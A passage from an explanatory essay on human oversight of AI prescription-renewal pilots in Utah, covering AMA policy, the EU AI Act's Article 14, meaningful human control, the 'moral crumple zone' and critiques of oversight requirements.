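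A visit to renew a prescription can reveal symptoms that nobody was looking for. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. Even if software asks about rashes, a patient may not think theirs is worth reporting, but a doctor would see it.

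Officials replied that the AI asks about side effects and interactions, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. A doctor who approves a renewal request by email doesn't see a rash either. So the objection is strongest for drugs that need regular measurements, and much weaker for drugs that a doctor would have renewed without an appointment.

The state seems to have accepted part of the criticism. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, lists better access to patients' records and better continuity of care among the changes to the pilot. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board oversees its reviews. Doctors outside the program asked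 for these improvements, and some could have been made before the first patient took part.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, addressed this subject at its annual meeting in June 2026. Its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* states that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and opposes letting AI replace physician review when insurers decide what to cover. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* lists further conditions for AI that diagnoses or prescribes. The tool must work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and auditable data must show that it is safe and effective.

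Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on AI, told Pierce that replacing physicians' decisions would break down their relationship with patients. At its best, that relationship comforts patients and gives doctors evidence. A patient who stopped taking her pills for a painful personal reason, or because she couldn't afford them, may tell a doctor she has known for ten years but leave it off a form.

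 Other patients find it easier to admit such things to a machine, and those without a regular doctor have no relationship to lose.

Physicians also have a professional interest in this dispute, because much of their income and status depends on the right to prescribe. The AMA has long campaigned against giving nurse practitioners and pharmacists more independence. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence for the AMA's claims, but they don't make the claims false. The companies have an interest too, and Doctronic's interest in selling renewals is at least as direct as the physicians'.

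### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act falls between the two camps. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The article does not require a clinician to approve each output beforehand, so a system could act without that approval and comply, although national laws on who may prescribe would still apply.

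The EU has postponed these duties to two dates. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The individually listed uses include the triage of emergency patients, so developers of triage software should check which date applies to them.

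Servy, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges*, say that most AI in medical devices counts as high-risk, but that devices a hospital builds and uses only in-house do not. A European hospital that developed its own version of CHARTwatch might therefore have no duty under Article 14. Servy and colleagues also describe how strict rules can hinder research. They abandoned a planned trial of 800 arthritis patients, partly because permission to test their software required nearly as much documentation as permission to sell it.

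Article 14 is right to mention automation bias, but being aware of the bias gives doctors little protection. In the Lahore trial, flawed advice misled even doctors trained to judge AI critically. The power to override the AI doesn't help when the doctor makes the same mistake. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such "false confirmation" occurs in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the AI are.

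### Meaningful human control

If approving every output is not always necessary or effective, control needs another definition. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

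A renewal system meets the first condition only if it stops for the facts that would make a good doctor stop. Utah's second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, passes patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, so it meets the condition for those facts. A system that renews lisinopril without a recent blood pressure reading fails the condition, however many people supervise it, because blood pressure is one of the main reasons for changing the dose.

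The second condition is that the system's actions trace back to a person. Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name of a licensed physician. That meets the condition if the physician helped write the rules, knows where the system fails and can suspend it, but not if the company merely uses her license.

On this account, a doctor need not see each case. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want more clinician involvement, arguing that AI can help establish what could be done for a patient, but that deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom and a response to the patient as a suffering person. Their five requirements include the primacy of clinical judgment and a ban on forced automation. They concede that a clinician who refuses, without justification, to use a tool proven to reduce errors is failing in their duty.

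Their argument is persuasive for a choice between surgery and palliative care, which depends on what the patient values. It is much less persuasive for the choice of an acne cream, because few patients need a moral interpreter to make it. Forbidding software to make simple choices like this in order to protect the harder ones would leave some people without treatment.

### The moral crumple zone

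In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but an indicator light had misled them because it showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

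The physician named on an AI's prescriptions could end up in the same position. Suppose a system sends out 2,000 renewals a month under one doctor's name, and she reviews a random 10% and never sees the other 1,800. If one renewal in 200 is harmful, ten harmful renewals go out each month, and on average her sample will include one of them.

Utah has tried to make companies share responsibility for harm caused by their AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must carry insurance against such harm and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors the experiment, sees this as an advantage over a ban because a regulatory sandbox settles responsibility in advance. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that the state has agreed not to enforce certain conduct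 rules against the companies in the newer pilots and some of their clinicians.

But these agreements bind only state officials. Patients can still sue, and the standard of care hasn't changed. A court would have to decide whether a doctor was negligent in a case she never saw, and the agreements don't specify how. In Utah, it is fairly clear who must pay but unclear who is responsible for the decision.

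### Can oversight make things worse?

In a 2022 critique, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight then does harm by making flawed tools look safe enough to adopt. He proposes that agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

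Utah's answer to its licensing board fits this pattern. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend the pilot because a physician reviewed every refill, which it said ensured that the pilot was already operating safely. It cited no evidence that the reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, and the trials described earlier give reason to doubt that a reviewer's presence is enough. The state could have run a simple test by planting some unsuitable renewals among the real ones, blocking the planted ones from reaching a pharmacy, and counting how many the doctors approved.

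Green's critics can fairly reply that imperfect review still prevents some harm, as it did in the heart-sound experiment. Removing doctors because they miss errors would leave patients less protected unless something better replaced them. Green's proposal is compatible with human review, as long as someone has tested that review. Parts of Utah's program come close to what he wants, since the state publishes its agreements, sets benchmarks and can cancel a pilot at any time.

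A similar reply applies to Elish's moral crumple zone. The remedy is to match responsibility to control, which can mean giving the doctor more power as well as less blame. The company chose the questions the AI asks, so it should be responsible for any missing question. The state decided how many reviewed cases were enough, so it should have to defend that number. The doctor can reasonably be held responsible for the renewals she checked, but for the rest only if she could have changed the rules or stopped the system. The AMA has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures.

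Some would go further and treat the software like a doctor. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah has in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and other experts don't oppose this in principle, but want standards as rigorous as those for people. In one of the long-term models on Utah's slides, software would complete a "digital residency" monitored by the state. Such a license could control what the software is allowed to do, and suspending it would stop every copy at once. But the law would still have to name a person or company to explain decisions to injured patients.
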